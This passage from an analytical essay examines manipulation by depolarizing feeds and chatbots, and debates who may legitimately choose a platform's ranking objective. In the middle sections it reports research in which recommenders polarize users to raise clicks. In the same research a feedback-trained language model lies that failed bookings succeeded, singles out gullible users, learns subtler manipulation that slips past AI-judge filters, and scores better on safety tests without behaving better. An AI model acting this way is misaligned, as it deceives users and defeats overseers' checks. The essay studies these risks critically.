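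Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, break the question into four parts:

- **Incentive:** whether changing people increases the system's reward in training
- **Intent:** whether the system behaves as if it were planning how to get that reward
- **Covertness:** how far people are unaware of what it is doing
- **Harm:** whether the change leaves them worse off

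If the platform rewards the ranking for warmer ratings, the ranking has an incentive to change Ruth. A fixed rule that moves friendly posts up has no intent, although its designers may. A ranking that switched to babies once dogs stopped making her ratings warmer would come closer to having intent. Harm is the most disputed factor, because judging it requires a comparison with how Ruth would otherwise have felt, and her old feed was not a neutral baseline. Carroll and colleagues don't settle how to combine incentive, intent, harm and covertness, but they think manipulation probably has to be covert. If Ruth knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it, they would call it persuasion.

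Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, argues instead that manipulation is careless influence, and that it can be done openly. Influence is careless, on this view, when the influencer doesn't care whether the method gives people reasons to think or feel as intended. A campaigner's dog, for example, is no reason to think better of the campaigner's case on rents. The definition suits software because it doesn't require the software to have intentions. Optimizing only for a thermometer rating is careless in this sense, because the objective doesn't include whether people are given reasons.

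The definitions come apart when the details of the feed change:

| | Only likable opponents, in secret | A representative selection, in secret | Only likable opponents, with Ruth's knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Manipulative | Probably not, since it corrects a bias | Not manipulative |
| Induced mistake | Manipulative | Not manipulative | Manipulative if she still misjudges the group |
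| Careless influence | Manipulative | Not if the designers chose it for accuracy | Manipulative |

Noggle's test seems the most important for a system meant to improve understanding. A feed that leaves Ruth with a false picture of tenants has failed at its purpose, even if she knew about the ranking and agreed to it.

### Why a reward for changed attitudes favors deception

The case against rewarding attitude change directly runs as follows:

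1. A system that earns reward for changing an attitude gains from any means that changes it.
2. Some effective means deceive people or bypass their judgment.
3. Training makes a system more likely to repeat whatever earned the most reward.
4. So unless something else penalizes those means, the system will tend to use them.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but the third is only roughly true. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may have too little data or training to learn how to act on an incentive. The incentive is also weak if the system has little power over people.

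The second premise is the one most open to challenge. In the large persuasion experiments, telling a chatbot to invent facts did not make it more convincing. But the argument doesn't need lies to work better on average. If *T* is the set of true messages a system could send, *F* the set of false ones, and Δ(*m*) the change that message *m* produces, then

$$\max_{m \in T \cup F} \Delta(m) \;\ge\; \max_{m \in T} \Delta(m)$$

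A system that is free to lie has more messages to choose from than an honest one, so its best message is at least as effective. The two systems' best messages are equally effective only when some true message works at least as well as every false one. That may be common when a subject has plenty of striking facts and rare when the facts are dull.

Suppose a developer wants landlords and tenants to feel warmer toward each other and can send one of two messages. The accurate one says that their associations have met twice, agree that tenants need more notice of rent increases, and still disagree about a cap. It warms feelings by 2 degrees. The false one says that the associations have signed a compromise, and it warms feelings by 5 degrees. Apart from those two effects, the scores below are invented to show how the four kinds of objective can differ.

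| What the objective rewards | Accurate message | False message | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content: reasons and respect, from 0 to 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Accurate |
| Bridging: the lower of the two groups' approval rates | 50% | 75% | False |
| Attitude change, in degrees | 2 | 5 | False |
| Discussion quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Accurate |

Only the attitude row follows from the 2 and the 5. The content score has the advantage of leaving out the extra 3 degrees, but it doesn't measure truth either. The false announcement would score 0.7 or more if someone rewrote it with invented reasons and a respectful tone. The accurate message gets a better discussion score because it leaves people something to discuss, whereas news of a signed deal ends the argument. A false claim that started a thoughtful debate could still score well, unless somebody in the debate checked it.

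### When both sides are fooled

Bridging selects the false message here because both groups like it. The Community Notes formula has the same limitation. If raters at opposite ends of the political line both rate a false note helpful, the formula in the simplified example with Ruth's rent figures gives it a helpfulness of 0.5, the same score an accurate note would get, and X would show it.

Cross-group approval protects against falsehoods only to the extent that the two sides make different mistakes. Suppose each side has a 30% chance of believing a false claim. If their errors are independent, both believe it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so bridging blocks most of the falsehoods that would have fooled one side. If the two sides always fall for the same claims, both believe it 30% of the time, and bridging blocks no more falsehoods than requiring one side's approval would.

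Community Notes mostly deals with claims that flatter one party, where the two sides' errors are closer to independent. Both sides are more likely to share an error when the claim is good news about a compromise, a plausible statistic from an official-looking source, or a slur against an unpopular minority. A language model that writes text to win approval from both sides is rewarded for finding these shared errors, whereas human raters come across them only by chance.

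### Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

A recommender can also raise its score by changing what users like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose tastes drifted toward whatever they expected to see more of. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The team compared a recommender that considered only the next click with one that used reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to maximize engagement over time. The second recommender pushed users toward similar tastes that made their choices more predictable.

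The researchers then scored the same recommendations by two other standards, the users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They treат random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Adding both scores to the objective penalized the recommender for moving people too far from either set of tastes.

| Recommender | Engagement with current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
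|---|---|---|---|
| Next click only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalty fixed most of this but reduced engagement by 30%, which the paper describes as a slight loss. The simulation also made it easy for the recommender to raise engagement by changing users' tastes, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often.

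*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that has 30 chances to show a simulated user an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulation assumes that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, as some experiments on real users have found. The recommender learned to infer which side the user was on, then show mostly articles from the opposing side, and then spend the second half of the session showing articles from the user's own side, which the user now clicked more often.

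A recommender can get more clicks from a left-wing user by first showing them some right-wing articles. Suppose a strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a right-wing one. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. If eight right-wing articles raised the chance for left-wing ones to 75%, the highest the simulation allows, and the other 22 articles were left-wing, the average total would be 8 × 0.10 + 22 × 0.75, or about 17 clicks.

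The gain was less impressive in the simulation itself, because a cruder strategy that didn't aim to polarize anyone earned similar rewards. Training still produced the polarizing strategy every time. That strategy treated centrists normally because nothing it showed them changed their tastes. An outsider who saw only the middle of a session might have praised the feed for exposing people to opposing views.

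Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a useful test. A recommender exploits its influence if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected users' preferences.

Later work makes a simple technical fix look less likely. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a man called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Showing him the first one costs the system 100 points. Each one after that earns 100, because the converted Bob is now doing the scoring. Over *H* steps the total is

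$$-100 + 100(H - 1)$$

which is positive whenever *H* is more than 2, so the system converts him.

Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences prevents this, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that the system's best choice was often to do nothing.

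They also note that the same numbers can describe a change most people would welcome. Ruth might dislike the first well-argued post by a tenant and later be glad she read it. The formula doesn't distinguish her from Bob. A penalty for changing people would discourage both manipulation and learning, so a developer still has to look at how the change happened.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through and to agree with extreme political views. When only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, it learned to target them using hints that they were gullible or dependent, and treated everyone else properly. The researchers wrote those hints into the users'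 descriptions, so real users would be harder to tell apart, though a chatbot with a long memory would have more information about them.

### Safeguards

The best protection is to reward content or process and measure attitudes only for auditing. If the reward depends only on the text of a message, a system gains nothing by changing the reader. A reward for discussion quality is less secure, because the people in the discussion affect the score. A moderator bot might raise its score by making people stop caring about the rent cap, since they would then be more polite.

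A team can also optimize for attitude change indirectly, through its choice of which version to launch. For example, it might train ten versions of a chatbot on content alone, measure how much each warms its users' attitudes, and launch the one with the largest effect. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that repeatedly retraining and tuning recommenders can create similar pressure. An audit should therefore be able to block a version without ranking the versions that pass.

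An average can conceal the manipulation of a small group of users. If a chatbot shifts 2% of users by 5 degrees through deception and does not affect the rest, the average moves by 0.1 degrees, far too little for an ordinary trial to detect. Auditors would need to look separately at users who seem dependent on the chatbot or easily led.

They should also ask people directly instead of inferring attitudes from clicks. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains that a temporary change to a feed can have lasting effects because of what the recommender learned during it. If Ruth still gets posts from tenants a month after a trial, she may always have been willing to read them, and the system had never shown her enough of them to detect this.

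Accuracy checks address deception more directly. If a checker catches a false message with probability *q* and deducts *λ* degrees from its reward, the accurate message in the example wins when

$$2 > 5 - q\lambda, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda > \frac{3}{q}$$

If a checker catches 60% of falsehoods, the penalty must exceed 5 degrees, and if it catches only 10%, the penalty must exceed 30. But the catch rate *q* doesn't stay fixed, because training favors the falsehoods that the checker misses. Williams and colleagues found something like this when they used AI judges to filter problematic conversations out of the training data. The filter helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which is arguably worse than no improvement.

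Checking claims one at a time also misses misleading selections of true claims. Carroll and colleagues give the example of discouraging someone from boarding a plane by listing recent crashes. Walter's midpoint chatbot similarly gave each side of the Ukraine debate a different accurate figure. To catch this, a checker has to compare what a system tells people on opposing sides.

Consent helps if people know what they are agreeing to. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance what influence they want, and afterward whether they approve of the changes in themselves. Both answers are needed because Bob, once converted, would approve of his conversion. Ruth could meaningfully ask a platform to "show me posts that help me understand tenants," and a setting could record that request. Accepting a clause on page 30 of the terms of service is not meaningful consent, even if it gives the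 platform some authority.

Being able to leave protects users less than it seems to. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting, and cites surveys in which users report being strategic about what they consume. The model draws on the idea that opinions return to a baseline once the influence eases. On X, however, accounts that people followed while using the algorithmic feed would have stayed in their feeds after they switched to the chronological one. Ruth also has to notice an influence before she can decide to leave it.

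### Would the effect survive disclosure?

Disclosure would answer the objection that the influence is hidden, but it might also remove the benefit. Participants in the feed trials agreed to install a browser extension but didn't know which ranking they got, so the trials didn't test whether polarization would still fall if people knew how their feed was ranked.

Earlier results only hint at what would happen if they knew. Telling people that a discussion bot was an AI didn't significantly change its effect, but they weren't told what effect it was meant to have on them. A notice that reads "We are showing you nicer tenants so that you will dislike tenants less" could easily annoy someone like Ruth. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) comes closer to the right test. It describes an interface that exposes a chatbot's manipulative tactics during a conversation, and uses changes in people's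 beliefs to judge whether the warning counteracts those tactics.

For feeds, researchers could randomly assign both the ranking and the notice:

$$\text{effect of disclosure} = (\text{new feed} - \text{old feed})_{\text{told}} - (\text{new feed} - \text{old feed})_{\text{not told}}$$

Some of the people who are told should keep the old feed, and the notice should say only that they might have the old feed or the new one. Otherwise participants might report warmer feelings just because they know the researchers expect them to.

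Such a trial would have to be very large. The estimate combines four groups instead of two, which doubles its standard error for the same total number of participants. If disclosure halved the effect, the difference to detect would also be half the size of the original effect. Detecting it as reliably as a blind trial detects the original effect would therefore take 16 times as many participants. If the blind trial needed 1,000 people, this one would need 16,000, which is realistic for a platform but not for most academics.

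The result would also help decide whether the feed manipulates people. The philosopher Alan Strudler, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes manipulation as a process that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain" of events. If telling Ruth about the ranking eliminated the effect, the feed would fit that description. If the effect survived, the feed would not be manipulative by Strudler's test but might still be by Noggle's, because people can be misled by a selection even when they know it is slanted.

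Whether manipulation causes the harm its critics fear is also partly a factual question. Susser and colleagues believe its deeper harm is to people's autonomy. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to them, argues that nobody can show this without testing it.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Two of the bans in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which have applied since February 2025, concern manipulation. The first covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if the system leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The second covers systems that distort behavior in a similarly harmful way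 by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

A ban applies only if all of its conditions are met, so most depolarizing systems would probably be legal. Ruth's likable feed works without her knowledge, but it is hard to identify a decision that it caused, and feeling 5 degrees warmer toward tenants is not a significant harm. A chatbot that used false statistics to change votes just before an election would come closer to being banned. It would be deceptive and would affect a decision, but a regulator would still have to argue that a changed vote is a significant harm to the voter or to someone else.

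The clearest violation would involve a more personal loss. Suppose a chatbot trained to make tenants feel warmer toward their landlords falsely tells Omar that his landlord has withdrawn an eviction notice. Omar feels much better about the landlord, but he misses the deadline to contest the notice and loses his home.

Even then, lawyers could argue about the word "purposefully" if nobody had told the chatbot to lie and it had learned in training that lying worked. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which discussed a draft containing the same word, proposed treating a system as having intent if it appears to plan how its behavior affects an objective. This test would distinguish a systematic pattern from an accident without requiring the system to think like a person. Under the final Act, the distortion can be an effect of the technique rather than its objective, and the preamble adds that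 a company need not have intended the harm. But neither point fully settles whose purpose counts when no person chose the technique.

The Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities also has a gap, because its list of vulnerabilities doesn't include gullibility. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained picked out users who seemed gullible or too dependent on it. Unless those users were also vulnerable because of age, disability or circumstances, a regulator would have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

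## Paternalism and legitimacy: who may choose the objective

Suppose a platform avoids manipulation. It tells Ruth that her feed will favor constructive posts starting Monday, explains how the new ranking works, and uses only accurate material. She could still object that she never asked anyone to improve her, and ask who gave the company the right to decide how landlords and tenants in her city should argue.

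The first complaint is about paternalism and the second is about legitimacy, and either can apply without the other. A seat-belt law is paternalistic even though an elected parliament has the authority to pass it. A company that hides threats to protect the people they target isn't being paternalistic, but it may lack the authority to decide what counts as a threat.

### Is re-ranking paternalistic?

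On the standard philosophical account, which *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media* sets out, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent and is done for their own good.

The company told Ruth about the change but didn't ask her, so she hasn't consented. The change is meant for her own good if managers think that understanding tenants will make her life better, but it's an ordinary business decision if they only want fewer users to quit.

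Interference is harder to show. Ruth can still follow the landlords' group, search for its posts and write what she likes. *Epistemic Paternalism and Social Media* makes a similar point about Click-Gap, a measure Facebook announced in 2019. It demoted websites that got a disproportionate share of their traffic from Facebook, a possible sign of low quality. Readers lost no options. The sites' publishers lost reach, but Facebook wasn't demoting the sites for the publishers' own good. On the standard account, Click-Gap therefore wasn't paternalistic toward either group.

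That definition excuses platforms too easily. Suppose Molly knows that her friend Ray gets distracted while cooking and would refuse if she offered to buy him a smoke alarm. She buys one anyway, expecting him to install it once he has it. She is treating him paternalistically, even though she hasn't interfered with his liberty. The chapter uses this case to argue for the philosopher Shane Ryan's definition, which says that people act paternalistically when they act regardless of someone's wishes because they judge that it might be good for that person. Click-Gap fits this definition because Facebook wouldn't turn it off for users who objected. Ruth's new feed fits it too, unless she can turn it off.

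Paternalism of this kind can still be justified. The chapter defends Click-Gap by arguing that people generally want accurate beliefs and so would endorse the change if they thought about it. It counts a change as making people "epistemically better off" only if their beliefs on a question that interests them improve in at least one respect and get worse in none.

That standard is harder for a bridging feed to meet. Someone can want accurate beliefs about tenants without wanting to like them more. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no improvement in news knowledge or empathy, and a formula that ranks controversial topics lower could leave Ruth knowing less about the rent cap. The defense of Click-Gap would apply to a feed that corrected her beliefs about what tenants want, but not to one that only made her feel friendlier toward them.

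### No feed is neutral

The company could again point out that some post has to come first. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, explains why this problem is worse online than in a physical city. A government can set limits on what people do in a public square and otherwise leave them alone. A platform's designers have to decide what people can do at all, then which posts to make more visible. If they refuse to judge the posts, the platform still ranks them, and Lazar thinks the ranking will favor extreme and emotional ones.

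*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* argues that engagement ranking favors individualistic values such as enjoyment and novelty. A feed that perfectly mirrored what users already liked wouldn't be neutral either. In *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, Aytac points out that such a feed gives minority views less visibility, which makes it harder for them to become majority views. Chronological order also has a bias, since it favors people who post often.

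Someone had already designed Ruth's old feed, so she can't complain that the company should have left it alone, though this doesn't make every design acceptable.

Lazar distinguishes neutral effects, which are probably impossible, from neutral justification, which means defending a rule with reasons that people with different values can share. Ruth and Omar could both accept that people should be able to argue about rents without receiving threats, but they may not both accept that landlords and tenants ought to like each other. A platform can therefore defend some parts of a bridging objective more easily than others, even if no part has neutral effects.

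### What Ruth wants to want

Another reply is that engagement ranking doesn't respect people's wishes in the first place. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires, such as wanting not to want one. Ruth may stop at every joke about tenants and wish she didn't.

Clicks and viewing times can't reveal that wish. Brown notes that someone who watches a video for twelve seconds may have enjoyed it, hated it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, or been talking to their spouse. A system that records only the twelve seconds will recommend more of the same in every case. Brown also cites an experiment in which 78% of participants kept using hard-to-override limits on their own screen time without being paid to. Evidently, many people want help resisting what they click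 on.

Overriding Ruth's clicks could therefore bring her feed closer to what she wants. But that doesn't mean she wants a bridging feed. An engineer who assumes she does is guessing at her second-order desires with even less evidence than her clicks provided. Brown concludes that platforms should ask people what they want and explain their recommendations.

What people say they want can conflict with bridging. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge liked the new feeds slightly less, and a feed based on users' answers in the Twitter audit would have cut posts from their political opponents. Respecting stated preferences and exposing people to the other side are different goals, so a company can't justify one by appealing to the other.

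But people can endorse things they don't enjoy, so a worse experience doesn't settle the matter. Aytac gives the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette but, as a citizen, favors a smoking ban. Ruth might find tenants' posts irritating and still think she ought to read them. Explaining to her at the end of a trial how the feed had worked, then letting her choose which feed to keep, would be a fairer test than asking how she enjoyed it.

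Asking people what they want also has a limit, because they can't request what they don't know about. Brown describes a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual partly because of what Netflix and Spotify kept recommending. If she had specified everything in advance, she might never have seen those recommendations. Brown suggests that a platform could point out a pattern and ask about it. For example, it could tell Ruth that she has read several long posts by tenants this month and ask whether she wants more. The platform would make her aware of the option but leave the choice to her.

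### Protecting other people

The company could also say that it is acting to protect other people, not for Ruth's own good. If it demotes a post that threatens a tenants' campaigner, it does so for the campaigner's sake. Preventing harm to others isn't paternalism, and even people who dislike interference usually accept it as a reason to limit what someone can do.

This reply works well for threats and harassment, where the victim is identifiable, but less well for cold feelings. To use it there, the company would have to show that raising Ruth's rating of tenants from 30 to 35 degrees makes someone else safer. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found no significant effect on support for partisan violence, and in the mock-feed experiment by Jia and colleagues, feeds that reduced animosity didn't change support for undemocratic practices. Until someone finds such an effect, the case for making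 people like each other rests on the idea that less hostility is good for society, and somebody has to have the authority to decide that.

### The right to decide for everyone

Lazar argues that power over others has to pass three tests: what it is used for, how it is used, and who uses it. A platform that reduced hostility fairly and effectively could still fail the third test. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board. Its decisions often seem reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but its authority comes from Facebook's decision to create it. In his view, authority to govern has to come from the people subject to it, through democratic procedures.

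Lazar contrasts delivering a targeted advertisement, which influences people without governing them, with preventing copyright infringement, which governs them by enforcing a rule about what they may do. A bridging objective is closer to governing, because it sets a standard for how people should address each other and gives less reach to those who fall short of it.

The stakes for any one person may be small, since most users lose little when a post drops ten places. Lazar replies that small effects add up over millions of people, and that some of the goods involved are collective, such as a calmer public debate, which no one can have alone. He compares someone who acts alone to secure a group's shared good to revolutionaries who declare a territory independent without its people's support. Even if the revolutionaries are right about independence, they don't have the authority to declare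 it.

His standard is demanding, and it leaves open which community should authorize a platform that operates in a hundred countries. But the less power a platform exercises, the less authority it should need. A small feed that people choose to join, such as MySky, exercises little power. Facebook would need a much stronger claim to authority to make the same ranking its default.

### When conflict is worth having

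Some critics doubt that anyone should try to calm politics down. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe holds that conflict between groups is a permanent part of democracy. On her view, known as agonism, democratic politics should turn enemies, who want to destroy each other, into adversaries, who accept each other's right to fight for their side. She distrusts consensus because she thinks it always excludes somebody.

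Calming a conflict can also favor whoever benefits from the current rules. If Ruth's city has no rent cap and the argument dies down, rents stay uncapped, which benefits landlords. If the city already had a cap and landlords were campaigning to repeal it, the same calm would help tenants.

In *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, Clyde (2022) applies a similar worry to Ovadya's proposal for bridging-based ranking. He fears that a system optimized for bridging will treat disagreement as a defect and soften or silence opposing views. He asks whether climate campaigners should have to tone down alarming news, and argues that society sometimes needs extremes to move forward. The civil rights movement offers some support for his argument. In 1961, 61% of respondents to a Gallup poll disapproved of the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the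 American South to challenge segregation, and 22% approved.

Suppose tenants in Ruth's city start a rent strike and post about it every day. Only 10% of other residents approve of the posts at first, but their approval rises by 8 points each week they see the posts, because they learn why the tenants are striking. One feed shows the posts from the start. Another shows them widely only if at least 40% of each group approves.

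| | Approval among other residents, posts shown | Approval among other residents, 40% required |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% |
| After two weeks | 26% | 10% |
| After four weeks | 42% | 10% |

The posts would pass the test after four weeks of exposure, but the bridging feed never gives them that exposure. Aytac describes this bias toward existing opinion, which would occur even if nobody at the company had a view on rents.

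The same numbers could apply to a movement that slanders immigrants and wins people over by repetition. The formula would hold that movement back too, and most people would be glad. But it doesn't distinguish unpopular movements that deserve a hearing from those that don't. Neither does engagement ranking, which would probably spread both if both attracted enough angry replies.

Defenders of bridging can answer that Ovadya and Thorburn's goal of more productive conflict sounds much like Mouffe's goal of turning enemies into adversaries. Whether a feed does this depends on what it measures. Penalizing threats and dehumanizing language fits Mouffe's view well, but requiring approval from both sides fits it badly. So does penalizing moral outrage, since a striker may have good reason to be outraged.

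The platform could show the strike posts to a random 5% of other residents for a month before judging them. In the example, approval in that group would reach 42% and the posts would qualify for everyone. The platform could also ask people whether a post helped them understand the strikers' demands, instead of whether they approved of it. These remedies weaken the agonist objection without removing it, because someone still has to choose the sample size, the length of the trial and the question.

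### Leaving it to the company

At present, the company that runs a recommender or chatbot usually chooses its objective. The company understands the system, can change it quickly, and loses money if users leave. Newspaper editors also choose front-page stories without asking voters.

A city's readers can often choose among newspapers, and no editor controls how they talk to one another. But Aytac counts only five social media platforms with a market share above 1%, and a landlord who leaves one can't take her tenants, neighbors and landlords' group with her. Lazar notes that Mark Zuckerberg could decide to change Facebook's feed to reduce polarizing posts, and that this would affect billions of people. Zuckerberg could reverse that change just as easily, even if users welcomed it.

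A company can use this power better by publishing its weights, applying them consistently and letting people appeal. That would make its decisions easier to challenge, but it wouldn't give users any part in making them.

### Leaving it to each user

If nobody has the right to choose for Ruth, perhaps she should choose for herself, which would largely answer the charge of paternalism. Polls suggest that many people would choose something other than what they get. The figures below come from two YouGov surveys of Americans, *Social Media Preferences* and the more recent *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*.

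| | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as good, earlier survey | 76% | 48% |
| Preferred, 2026 | 46% | 26% |
| Preferred by the heaviest users, 2026 | 38% | 44% |

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that the heaviest users may have learned to like the algorithm, but it's also possible that people who like it use social media more. It also reports that the preference for chronological order is strongly related to age. In the earlier survey, only 35% thought it would be good to have an editorial team or trusted user select posts, and 48% thought it would be bad. This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to curate a better debate on other people's behalf, though it doesn't show how people would rate a bridging feed.

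New tools make choosing easier. Users can now describe what they want in ordinary language, as with the system that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025) present in *CTRL-Rec*. It adds a term to the usual ranking score:

$$\text{score} = \text{engagement score} + w \times \text{match with the request}$$

Suppose Ruth asks for respectful posts by tenants. A joke about tenants scores 0.8 for engagement and 0 for matching her request, while a tenant's thoughtful post scores 0.5 and 0.9. The thoughtful post ranks higher only if *w* is above one third. If the company sets *w* at 0.2, the joke still ranks first despite Ruth's request. Carroll and colleagues suggest that users could set *w* too. In their study, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, felt more in control and more satisfied with their recommendations, but choosing films is a much easier case than choosing whom to argue with.

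The main difficulty is that few people use controls at all. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, note that only a small fraction of users ever build a custom feed on platforms that allow it. In their ten-day trial on YouTube Shorts, all 15 participants could tell the software what they wanted to see. Participants who had to take the initiative refined their preferences 0.14 times on average, while those the software prompted as they browsed did so 11.5 times. Videos that participants wanted to see made up 49.3% of the prompted group's feeds, compared with 20.3% for the other group.

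Prompting helped in a small trial, but whoever writes the prompts influences the answers. More elaborate controls also have drawbacks. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* found that people had more trouble recognizing their own settings in a feed when they adjusted several values at once. For most users, whoever sets the default will still choose the objective.

Even if everyone chose carefully, individual choices wouldn't be enough to produce a collective good. If Ruth picks a constructive feed and her neighbors don't, politicians will keep writing insults for the neighbors' feeds. Aytac also worries that letting everyone buy their own algorithm would break up the shared space where citizens argue. Users' choices are a good reason to give them the feeds they pick, but those choices can't settle the default for everyone else.

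### Leaving it to the law

A legislature can set a default for everyone and has a better claim than a company to speak for the public. In *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, Hutchinson (2026) describes a move by Australia's government to make chronological feeds the default, and suggests that other countries may treat it as a trial. Such a rule is simple to check, but its effects may be modest. In the Twitter/X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching the algorithm off didn't change the political opinions they measured.

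The European Union's Digital Services Act leaves the choice of objective largely to the company, under supervision. The largest platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommender systems and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to civic discourse and elections. A platform could adopt bridging to reduce those risks, but the Act doesn't require it.

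In the United States, the First Amendment limits what lawmakers can require. Legislators in 34 states introduced more than one hundred bills on content moderation in 2021 and 2022, according to a count cited in *Islands of Algorithmic Integrity*, a law review essay. Texas and Florida passed laws restricting moderation based on viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned the challenges to both laws to lower courts, but the majority reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it curates a feed by its own standards, and that a state can't override those standards just to get a better balance of views. A law that ordered platforms to promote bridging posts would probably face the same objection. The majority left open whether a feed that responds only to users' behavior has the same protection. A company that deliberately ranks for constructive debate may therefore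 have a stronger free-speech defense than one that ranks purely by clicks.

Lawmakers may have more room to regulate who owns a platform. In 2025 the Court upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The essay warns that a broad reading of that decision could allow extensive state control over platforms. Federal judges have struck down some limits on feeds for children, according to Change Research (2026).

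Public opinion on regulating social media depends on the question. In a Change Research survey from around the end of 2024, Americans opposed government oversight of social media. But *Three in five Americans favor stronger oversight of social media companies* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that a bipartisan majority supported more rules for how the companies do business, including age checks. People can, without contradiction, want the government to regulate companies' conduct but not what adults read.

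Politicians have a direct interest in which posts voters see. Aytac compares letting them control the ranking to letting a defendant choose the jury. A government that could demote "hostile" posts might use that power against its critics, such as rent strikers protesting outside city hall.

### Leaving it to a random group of citizens

Aytac would instead give the decision to people who aren't running for office or selling advertisements. Each major platform would have a Citizen Board of Governance with 51 members, selected at random but balanced to reflect the platform's users and the population. Members would serve three years, with a third replaced every year. A board could inspect the company's algorithms, freeze or veto them, and commission new ones. Ten experts, one appointed by each of a country's ten biggest parties, would train and advise the members.

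The members could state what a new ranking should achieve, hire a university or the company's own engineers to build it, and check the results, so they wouldn't need to write code. When experts disagreed, the board could have them cross-examine each other in public. Social movements that collected enough signatures could send representatives to the hearings that set the board's agenda, so the rent strikers could explain what the approval formula had done to their posts. Courts could overturn decisions that restricted free speech or discriminated, but couldn't judge whether a ranking was good for democracy.

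Chance would still matter in a group this small. If 45% of the public favored a bridging default, simple random selection would produce a 51-member board with a majority in favor nearly one time in four. Balancing the sample would help somewhat, and deliberation could change members' minds. Aytac concedes that 51 is too few to represent a population accurately, but a larger board would be harder to run.

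The philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a more basic objection to letting such groups make policy: voters can't hold the members accountable by removing them. Deliberation may make this worse, because members who change their minds after months of hearings no longer think like the people they are supposed to represent. Those people would then have to accept conclusions they haven't reached themselves. Something similar happened to the participants in the Dallas weekend.

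Aytac replies that the boards would take power from private companies, which voters can't remove either, and not from parliaments. This is a good answer to anyone who prefers the present arrangement, but a weaker one to Lafont, because a country that takes this power from companies could give it to elected representatives instead.

As a compromise, a board could propose a default ranking and publish its reasons, and the legislature could reject the proposal by a large majority within a few months. Voters could then punish someone for a bad decision, and a governing party with a narrow majority couldn't bury its critics' posts. But a party with a large enough majority could still block any ranking that gave its opponents more reach, the power Aytac wanted to keep from politicians.
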